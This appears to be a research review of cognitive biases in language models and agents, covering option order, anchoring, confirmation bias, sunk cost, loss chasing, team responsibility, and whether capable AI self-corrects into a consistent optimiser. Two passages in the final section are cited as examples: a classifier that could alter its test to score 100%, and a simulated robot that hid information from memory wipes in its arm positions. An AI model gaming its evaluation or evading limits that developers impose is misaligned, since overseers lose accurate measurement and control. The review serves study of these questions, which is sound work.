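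An experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives better evidence because it separates copying people from choosing well. In one example, models learned that people had chosen 28 Tenits, a made-up currency, over 26 Tanas, another made-up currency. Those people may have wanted the larger number, so their choice does not show that they preferred Tenits. Yet models were much more likely to choose a safe option when it was paid in the currency people had picked. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations, close to the 0.82 in a study where people did prefer one currency. In its written reasons, GPT-4o inferred a preference for the currency in every case.

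How a researcher phrases the request affects whose choice the model gives:

| Whose choice | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person's | Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to assume it was a survey participant | 119% a year for dollars |
| A user's | Fish and colleagues told 16 models that they were choosing for a user | 3.8% to 11.4% a year |
| The model's own | Mazyaki and colleagues asked which option "you" would prefer | Answers varied widely, and Gemini and Qwen models often declined to choose |

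The studies also used different models and different sums of money. A better test would put all three requests to one model with the same sums, and also ask it to predict what most people would choose. If its "own" choices matched its predictions about people and differed from its advice, it would probably be simulating a person.

A model may also simulate people inaccurately. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini were given real participants' age, gender, education and income and predicted their choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants had made.

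Researchers sometimes assign a role because the model otherwise refuses to answer. Goli and Singh went further and wrote GPT's agreement to participate into the conversation themselves. These prompts can change the result as well as the number of answers. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups in a named experiment, it refused 23.8% of the time without a personality, 2.5% with an agreeable one and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. Bose's software at first recorded these refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes. Studies should report refusals separately because the remaining answers may not be typical.

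### The order and labels of the options

A model that always picks the first option will look extremely impatient if the researcher always lists the immediate payment first. Goli and Singh, like Fish and colleagues, therefore put each option first half the time. This stops the habit from shifting the average, but it also hides the habit, because the model then takes the immediate payment half the time whatever the amounts, as it would if it chose at random.

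Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, use a measure that separates the two:

order consistency = 1 − average of |p − q|

Here p is how often the model chooses a given option in one order, and q is how often it chooses the same option after the researcher swaps the order. If a model chooses between the two options at random, p and q are both about 0.5, so the score is close to 1. If it always picks the first option, p is 1 and q is 0, so the score is 0.

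Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. They adapted the gambles from classic examples to make recall less likely. The order of the gambles made almost no difference to leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. People responded to order more like the reasoning models. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the size of the effect may differ with other gambles.

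A model can pass an order check on one question and fail it on another. The small Qwen3 model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied chose based on the order of the options when it had to meet a deadline, but had a stable preference when there was no deadline.

Labels can have a similar effect. In a gambling task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Gemini favoured red boxes and DeepSeek avoided them just as strongly, while people and Claude showed little or no preference. *Machine Psychology* also warns that models favour words that are common in their training data. In the test by Mazyaki and colleagues, the answer was a digit from 1 to 8, so a habit of answering "3" would have looked like a discount rate. Reversing the list of questions would reveal such a habit, because the same digit would then imply a different rate.

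The best fix is to ask every question in each order and with different labels, then report both the average answer and how much the answers change.

### When nothing depends on the answer

Paying a chatbot for its answers would not make the choice real, because it cannot spend its winnings as people in an experiment can. Money matters to an agent only when it helps with a task, such as running a simulated business. A model might recommend patience in a survey but neglect later income in such a task, or do the reverse. Similarly, Abels and colleagues found that standard questionnaires did not consistently predict how models played games.

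*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) used three versions of the trolley problem to compare what models judged to be right with what they chose to do. In one, models had to judge whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible. In another, they had to decide whether to divert it. The third disguised the problem as a "trolley in the skies". Some models called diverting the trolley permissible but did not do it, while others called it impermissible but did it. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B were consistent across all three versions.

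A model can consistently call an act permissible and then decline to do it, because a permissible act need not be required. Diverting the trolley after calling it wrong is harder to defend. But the "action" was only an answer about an imaginary trolley, so the experiment shows that judgements and stated decisions can differ. It doesn't show how a model behaves when its choice has consequences.

A psychology question might state that a gamble has a 70% chance of paying $100, but an agent doing a real task usually has to work out the odds from past results. Ge and colleagues tested both formats, replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 earlier payoffs. With the list, the leading conversational models moved much further from choosing the highest average payoff. The change was modest in leading reasoning models but large in most of the smaller open ones. A question with stated odds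 can therefore make a model look more rational than it would be in a real task.

A model's overall choices may resemble people's but come from a different process. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had models choose repeatedly and see the results. Overall, the models chose much as people do, but they relied heavily on the most recent outcomes. Suppose a person and a model each take a risky option 40% of the time, but the model takes it mainly after a win. Their totals would match, but they would behave very differently during a winning streak. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) likewise warns that agreement between human and model choices does not by itself show a shared mechanism.

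Some tendencies may carry over from tests to other settings. In another test, Fish and colleagues had models assign workers to jobs over 30 rounds, trading off a company's revenue against equal pay. When a developer's models favoured equality more, people also tended to rate its models' writing as leaning more towards the US Democratic Party. This comparison covers only a few developers, and Fish and colleagues leave open whether the interest rates they measured predict behaviour elsewhere.

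The most direct way to check whether a model's survey answers match its behavior is to ask it about a trade-off in a survey and then build the same trade-off into a task. For example, an agent running a shop could be offered a refund of $100 today or $110 next week. Its goal would be the highest final balance, and it would have enough cash to wait. An agent that recommended waiting in the survey but took the $100 in the shop would have a bias that the survey didn't detect.

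### When the cause of a bias matters

When a model's job closely resembles the test, a bias in its answers matters to users whatever the cause. Someone who asks whether to take $100 now or $110 next week gets the same poor advice whether the model is impatient or imitates impatient people. A shopping assistant that favours the first product on a list will mislead customers even if it has no opinion about the products.

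The argument also applies to decisions people delegate to AI. Fish and colleagues cite a report that JPMorgan Chase plans to use AI to decide how to vote its clients' shares. They add that users often cannot specify everything they want, and that a model may then default to its own tendencies.

The reply fails when the trigger is missing from the real task. An accountant who asks a model to check an invoice will not tell it that it is in Asch's experiment, so the 0% conformity rate without the trigger is a better guide than the 83% rate with it. The reply also fails when a user wants a prediction. A market researcher who asks how customers would choose needs an answer that reflects their impatience, not sound financial advice.

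Knowing the cause of a bias also helps predict how a model will behave in a new situation. A bias that comes from recognising an experiment should disappear when the wording changes, while a habit of picking the first option could affect any list of options. A stable preference for early rewards should appear across many wordings and tasks, and would be the most worrying of the three in a system that runs long projects. The remedy also depends on the cause, since swapping the order of the options helps with a position habit but not with impatience.

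If outputs are what matter, a good score is reassuring only when the test resembles the job. A company that tested gpt-oss-120B with general-knowledge questions would find no anchoring. It might then let the model negotiate with suppliers, whose opening prices could act as anchors because the model may know little about the goods.

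## Biases in agents that search, invest effort and work in teams

When an agent has spent ten steps on a failing search, its next choice depends on a long record of earlier work, which a single question does not provide. Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any wording, and the seven models Kraishan tested leaned slightly against escalating a failing commitment. In longer tasks, however, past work changes what many agents do next, as do the order of search results and users' opinions.

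### The order of search results

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1,000 small invented worlds. Each world has 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, so no model could have learned the answer in training. The agent has a fixed number of tool calls, which it can use to search by keyword or open a document in full. Each search returns up to three titles with short extracts. A program generated the documents, so the researchers knew which ones supported the right answer and could record whether the agent found and opened them.

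The anchoring test changed only the order of the first page of results. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page always contained a document naming Ines Ashdown (the right answer), one naming Maren Morrow (a wrong answer) and an irrelevant one. Putting the Morrow document first instead of the Ashdown document raised the share of wrong answers in nine models, by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The rise was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate.

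When the prompt supplied all the evidence at once, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. But that prompt contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so a model could pick the answer with more documents. An agent that had to search had three calls, enough to run one search and open two documents, and its first page of results had one document on each side. Trusting the top result is a mild error in that situation, because real search engines rank pages partly by quality. Many agents declined to choose, including GLM-5 in 89% of runs, which limited how large the effect could be.

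The models also went wrong at different points. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong name in 43% of the 142 runs in which it didn't open the correct document, and in none of the 58 runs in which it did. MiniMax gave the wrong name in 66% of runs even after opening the correct document.

### A wrong suggestion from the user

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Xiao and Yu tested for it by having the user suggest a wrong answer, say they were unsure and ask the agent to check. The table compares these runs with runs in which the user suggested no answer. The last column shows how accuracy changed when the researchers also told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

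| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found opposing evidence | Opened opposing evidence | Effect of the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | +30.1 |
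| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | not tested |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. The share of Luna's searches that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. Searching for the name is a natural way to check it, but stopping there was a mistake. Qwen3-Next usually had the opposing evidence in its results but didn't open it, while GLM-5, Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax usually opened it and still lost accuracy. The instruction made MiniMax open more opposing documents but answer less accurately, so seeing contrary evidence does not always make an agent more accurate.

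Deference to the user could produce the same results as confirmation bias. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, and asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching did not significantly lower accuracy in any model. This fits deference better than attachment to a belief, but it is not conclusive. Agents in an invented world have no basis for a guess, so they may not have believed the hypotheses they stated.

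*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on guesses the models had formed themselves. It adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" learns little from proposing 8-10-12, because a "yes" fits many rules. Proposing 3-5-7 would expose the mistake, since the rule was any three increasing numbers.

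The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the current guess by the number that fitted it. In Wason's study, this ratio averaged 1.79 among people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 among those whose first rule was wrong. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across the 11 combinations of model and thinking mode that Jhaveri and colleagues tested, and those with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so thinking helped in some way other than raising the ratio.

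Two prompts borrowed from research on people raised the average success rate of the thinking models from 42% to 56%. One asks for a triple that is opposite in some respect to the last, and the other asks for two complementary rules at once. But the second prompt cut the success rate of Qwen3-32B without thinking from 33% to 10%.

Proposing cases that fit a guess isn't always a bias, because a fitting case can expose the error when the true rule is narrower than the guess. The hidden rules in this study were generally broad, which puts that strategy at a disadvantage. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) likewise reports that a high share of tests that fit the guess strongly predicted failure, in games where such tests could seldom rule anything out.

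### Staying on a dead end

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of the money, time or effort already spent on it. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which kept receiving funding after its early costs overran and its financial success became doubtful.

In Xiao and Yu's version, the agent must find out which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials founded. Four documents about the curator lead to the answer, while a trail through the organising committee leads nowhere. Before the agent began, the researchers filled its record with ten searches along the useless trail. They then checked whether any of its own searches turned to the useful one. Other agents began with no record, or with an equally long record of searches for irrelevant documents. If p is the share of agents that switched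 to the useful trail, then

p(no record) − p(dead end) = [p(no record) − p(irrelevant)] + [p(irrelevant) − p(dead end)]

The left-hand bracket shows the effect of having a long record of any kind, and the right-hand bracket shows the effect of the dead-end work itself. For Qwen3-Next the three shares were 100%, 87% and 23.5%, so length accounted for 13 points of the drop and the dead end for 63.5. For Opus 5, length had no effect and the dead end accounted for a 15-point drop, so it still switched in 85% of runs. Six other models showed drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax showed none. The researchers could not run this comparison on Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks invented records.

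In people, such persistence has been attributed to personal responsibility. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw reported that escalation of commitment was strongest when people had chosen the failing investment themselves. To test this in agents, Xiao and Yu gave them a written summary of the same dead-end steps, described either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in how often any of the ten models switched. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the notes were described as someone else's, the opposite of what Staw's account predicts, but this could be chance.

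This is evidence against the human explanation, but not decisive. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol switched equally often in both versions. If they switched almost every time, they showed little persistence that a sense of ownership could strengthen. One line of text also creates a much weaker sense of responsibility than a manager feels for a failing project.

The prompt may have encouraged persistence. It followed the invented record with an instruction to continue the investigation from where the agent had left off. An agent that took this literally would stay on the useless trail after a dead-end record, but would have no such trail to follow after an irrelevant one.

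In an exploratory test, the researchers rigged the agents' first five searches so that the agents did the dead-end work themselves. Opus 5 went on to an unrigged search in nearly every run and switched in 85% of those. Qwen3-Next reached an unrigged search in only 25 of 200 runs, but switched in 24 of them. Its large drop after an invented record may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats its own work.

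### Responsibility for a failing investment

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) put one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, through Staw's experiment. Playing a finance executive, the model gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done over five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. In half of the runs, a predecessor had made the first choice instead. The table shows the average amount that went to the division chosen first.

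| Who made the first choice | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model cut funding to failing divisions, and cut slightly more when it had made the mistake itself. When it advised a vice-president instead, it never backed a plan to reinvest in a division that had done badly. This result is hard to interpret because the model also backed only 12.6% of the plans to move money out of such a division.

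Two copies of the model behaved differently when they decided together. After exchanging three rounds of messages, they escalated their commitment to a failing investment in 46.2% of runs when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. But the paper also reports 46.2% and 99.2% as the average share of money that one division received in each group, with an overall average of 48.7%, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size. The 99.2% result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

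In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's education. On average, it gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. The executive's stock options were tied to the division, so the choice may have reflected self-interest rather than past commitment. The study had no comparison runs without the personal details.

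Staw's finding is uncertain even in people. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a failed replication in which 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025) found partial support for the effect of responsibility. When o4-mini moves money away from a failing division, it may therefore be behaving much as an ordinary participant would.

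There is better evidence that people pursue a goal for too long after a better one becomes available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a version of a task that measures this. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did. GPT-5 persisted more and so completed fewer goals, but when it gave up on one, it chose the next as well as people did.

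### Copying the record

An agent can persist with a failing approach even if it places no value on past effort. Language models are good at continuing patterns, such as ten similar searches in a row. According to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents imitate their earlier responses as if these were examples to follow, and do so more as the history grows. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stuck to their earlier reasoning with about the same strength whether it was good or bad. Schmied and colleagues saw a simple form of this in their smallest model, which kept pressing whichever button appeared most often in its history.

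Failed steps can also make an agent worse at whatever it tries next. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, interrupted the small model Qwen3-8B partway through simulated household tasks and added failed actions, with their error messages, to its record, without changing the state of the household or the number of moves left. Adding one to three failures lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, 1.9 to 3.8 points more than adding neutral text of the same length. Removing one real failure raised it by 2 to 2.5 points. These effects are small, but a long task can produce many failures.

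An agent that explores too little can also look committed to its strategy. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyzes 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, some of which had more than one problem. The agent settled too early on a poor strategy in 38 runs, failed to use information it had already gathered in 27, and repeated invalid actions despite clear error messages in 13.

The remedy depends on the cause. If a project continues because of a manager's pride, a company can hand it to someone else. But a new agent that receives the old agent's full record would also receive the pattern it contains. Giving the new agent a short summary or no record might work better, and researchers could test this by comparing all three options.

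### Chasing losses

Gamblers who chase losses raise their stakes to win back what they have lost. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) looked for loss chasing in six small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour and do not suggest that the models feel cravings.

Each model started with $100 and could play a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best choice was to stop at once. With a fixed stake of $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When models could choose any stake from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% of games ended in bankruptcy.

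The study measures loss-chasing as the average rise, after a loss, in the share of its remaining money that a model bets. The average was 58% when models chose their stakes and 10% when the stake was fixed. This measure exaggerates loss-chasing because the share can rise even when the stake doesn't. A player who bets $10 out of $100, loses, and bets $10 again has raised the share from 10% to 11.1%. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so random changes in the stake would push it up. The share also rose by 28% after wins.

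A further experiment with Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because it added one freedom at a time:

| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| The model picks once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model picks every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Bankruptcy became common only when the model could choose its stake again after a loss. It played about 16 rounds when it had that choice, but usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed. Some of this difference may arise because a player who has lost $70 of $100 can't cover the same stake again. At four different maximum stakes, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also went bankrupt more often on average when they could bet less than the maximum than when they had to bet all of it.

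In a second game, where every option except leaving lost money on average, asking models to set their own target raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%. The model raised its target during play in about half of those games. Imitation does not seem to explain much of the slot-machine result, since showing models an example of a gambler who kept raising the stakes increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. An instruction to maximise the expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed stakes.

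### Responsibility in teams

People in a group are sometimes less likely to act on a problem than a person alone, because each can leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested for it by giving the same programming job to either one agent or a team of one project manager and eight coders who could not message one another.

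The task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Treating only those 27 would cost an average of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 a patient.

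Teams built programs that were less safe than those built by single agents, and the size of the gap varied widely. The table shows the percentage of sepsis cases each arrangement caught minus the percentage caught by an ordinary team of the same model, in percentage points.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with both document and lead |
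|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 |

The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a safety document. The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's files. The safety document stated the program's safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. Having coders, the manager or dedicated reviewers approve each piece of work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did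 not reliably help either, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sepsis cases, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the five models, a single agent's advantage was 24.1 points, but it fell to 3.9 points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but not the behaviours, so part of that fall may reflect other differences between careful and careless runs.

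The same three behaviours explained less of the gap on a second job, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against limiting misinformation. A single agent's advantage there was 12.4 points, and the behaviours accounted for only 2 of them. A safety lead alone added 1.5 points, and the lead and document together added 8.5. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis job but the smallest on this one, about 3 points.

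Lower safety scores in these tests came with lower costs or more views, so they aren't simply errors. But the teams did depart from the balance that the same model struck when it worked alone. A coder that keeps to its own part of the program is also following instructions, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents that take initiative beyond their assigned task can cause harm too. A safety lead helped more than general appeals to responsibility, perhaps because the lead had explicit permission to change other agents' work. A leader also rescued the teams that Paliskara and colleagues had set competing for scarce testing capacity.

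All the models in the study were versions of Claude. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also reports a bystander effect, based on 22,500 interactions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4. Each model faced a logical problem that it could either solve itself or settle by going along with a group. The models exchanged no messages with other agents, so the effect does not seem to require an actual team.

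## Whether greater capability would turn a biased system into a consistent optimiser

Many of the biases described so far make agents worse at their own tasks. According to an argument older than today's language models, a sufficiently capable system would notice this and remove those biases. It would become a consistent optimiser, always choosing whatever best serves one fixed goal. If so, present bias in current models tells us little about much stronger ones.

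### The case for self-repair

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns against attributing human psychology to artificial minds. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, but an artificial mind need not. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Human impatience is therefore no reason to expect every machine to be impatient.

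The warning applies less strongly to language models, because they learn from what people write. Bostrom accepts that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motivations. A language model is much less like a person than such a copy would be, but it isn't a mind designed from scratch either.

Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man prefers agony next Tuesday to the slightest pain on any other day, though once Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could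 still be an excellent planner.

Parfit's man would reverse his choices much as a present-biased person does. On Monday he would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday, but once Tuesday came he would pay to switch to the milder one. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule out such a mind at any level of intelligence. To rule it out, the argument needs the further claim that an agent with inconsistent choices has a reason to become consistent, because others can exploit it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces this idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro.

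Take the chooser from the opening section, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 a week, and suppose she is due to receive $100 in week 52. A trader offers to swap this for $110 in week 53, for a fee of $1. The two payments are worth this much to her today:

- $100 in week 52: 0.7 × 0.99^52 × $100 = $41.51
- $110 in week 53: 0.7 × 0.99^53 × $110 = $45.20

The swap is worth $3.69 to her, so she pays the $1. In week 52 the trader offers to swap back for another $1. The $100 is now immediate, while the $110 is worth only $76.23 to her, so she pays again. She ends up with her original $100 in week 52 and has lost $2 in fees. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. A chooser with β = 1 would pay for the first swap, refuse the second and end up with $109 after the fee.

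The pump works only if she doesn't foresee that she will swap back. Suppose she is sophisticated, like Beth, who took a longer route to avoid the donut shop. She knows in week 0 that she would swap back in week 52, so the first swap would cost her two fees and gain her nothing. She refuses it and loses no money, but her β is still 0.7. Foresight is enough to avoid the sure loss, so the threat of exploitation doesn't by itself show that a capable agent would lose its present bias.

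She still has a reason to change. Today she prefers the $110 and would pay up to $3.69 for a swap she could not undo. An agent able to rewrite its own decision rules could get the same result by changing what it will want in week 52. Since β doesn't affect her comparisons between two future dates, the rule she would like to follow from tomorrow on has β = 1.

A hyperbolic discounter who rewrote her own decision rules would become consistent over time, but she still wouldn't discount exponentially. She would want her later self to keep using today's discount curve, measured from today's date. If k = 0.15 a week, that later self would wait from week 52 to week 53 for an extra 1.7%, whereas without the change she would demand an extra 15%.

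A present-biased agent might also never get round to repairing itself. If the work is immediate and the benefit comes later, the agent could keep postponing it, as people do with exercise. An agent that did not foresee its own delays could plan every day to fix itself tomorrow.

### Why avoiding exploitation may not be enough

Bales examines a more general version of the argument, which concludes that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. Expected utility is calculated like the average payoff of a gamble, but it replaces the money with how much the agent wants each outcome, and the odds with how strongly it believes each outcome will happen:

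EU(act) = sum over all possible states of Cr(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

Here Cr is the agent's degree of belief and U is its utility. Mathematicians have proved that an agent acts as if it maximised this sum when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** it can compare any two options, even if only to find them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
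- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough.

The next three claims in the argument are that breaking any of these conditions exposes an agent to a sure loss, that advanced AI will not be open to such losses, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three.

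No one has found a sure loss for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and still pay a penny when the risk is 0.01% or far smaller. Each penny buys a reduction in risk, although the behaviour looks odd. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) also disputes the argument for completeness, though Bales suspects that the argument succeeds.

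The claim that advanced AI will avoid exploitation matters more for present bias. Developers will work hard to make AI competent, and exploitable choices seem incompetent. But competition hasn't removed exploitable choices from companies. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it has circular preferences, which others could exploit, yet many successful companies decide this way.

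Bales argues that consistency protects an agent less than it seems to. The trader in the example has to know the chooser's preferences and be able to supply both payments. Someone who wants to exploit an AI could instead lie to it or use better knowledge of a market. Developers might therefore gain more by teaching the AI to detect fraud than by perfecting its consistency. Exact maximisation also requires an impractical amount of computation if the agent describes the world in fine detail.

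An AI that can correct its inconsistent preferences may still prefer not to. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a consistent successor that prefers A to C. The successor would swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the original AI's preferences. This objection is weaker for present bias, because the chooser in week 0 would fully approve of a later self with β = 1, meaning no present bias.

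Bales thinks a weaker claim is more plausible. The threat of exploitation may push advanced AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it often faces and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

He also shows that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility unless something limits what the agent can value. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. Her preferences seem circular, but she may value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. Similarly, the present-biased chooser might value having a plan to wait when it is week 0 and having cash in hand when it is week 52. She would then have got what she wanted for her $2. Calling the $2 a loss assumes that she cares about the payments themselves and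 not about when she chooses them.

### Would a system that isn't rational start to become so?

An agent has to be fairly rational already to notice a money pump and rewrite itself. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), David Krueger asks whether AI systems generally tend to become more rational as they become more capable. By rational he roughly means choosing actions for their consequences. His example is a program trained to sort data into categories as accurately as possible. If it could alter the test so that every item belonged to one category, it could score 100%. In his experience, typical programs of this kind don't do this even when they can.

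One argument that greater capability would turn a biased system into a consistent optimiser is that the simplest way to solve a complex task may be to run a goal-directed planner. Training that rewards success could then produce such a planner even if nobody designed the system to have one. Limits that developers impose can also fail. A commenter on the post recalled a simulated robot that kept information through periodic memory wipes by storing it in the position of its arms.

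Another commenter imagined an agent that is perfectly rational except for an unshakeable belief that 51 is prime. If it built a successor, it would see no need to make the belief unshakeable in the successor too, because it would expect any intelligent system to work out that 51 is prime. The successor could then discover that 51 is 3 × 17.

Krueger, by contrast, notes that rationality looks like a design choice. Developers can make an agent short-sighted or give it a faulty picture of the world, and more computing power would not necessarily undo this. People are intelligent but still highly irrational. Also, the agent with the false belief about 51 has only one flaw in otherwise perfect reasoning, whereas a language model has many and would have to use its flawed reasoning to find them.

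Krueger suspects that imperfect agents sometimes try to become more rational but can't get past certain limits, just as someone who keeps adding one never reaches infinity. A commenter on his post replied that even a 1% chance of convergence would justify many precautions, so people need not settle the question before taking them.

Training can also produce consistency more simply. Building an agent to pursue a human goal, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, is often the best way to achieve it. Developers who train an agent on the final result of a long project penalise any preference reversal that spoils the result, even if the agent never examines its own preferences. Present bias seems more likely to disappear this way than through self-repair, but this works only for the kinds of task that developers train on.

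### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* that larger models' preferences were more consistent with one another. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then checked the answers for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models the rate was below 1%.

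They also tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale of utility. Each outcome has an average utility μ and an amount of noise σ², and the predicted choice is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap the size of the combined noise gives 84%. In larger models, the scale predicted choices that the researchers had held back more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

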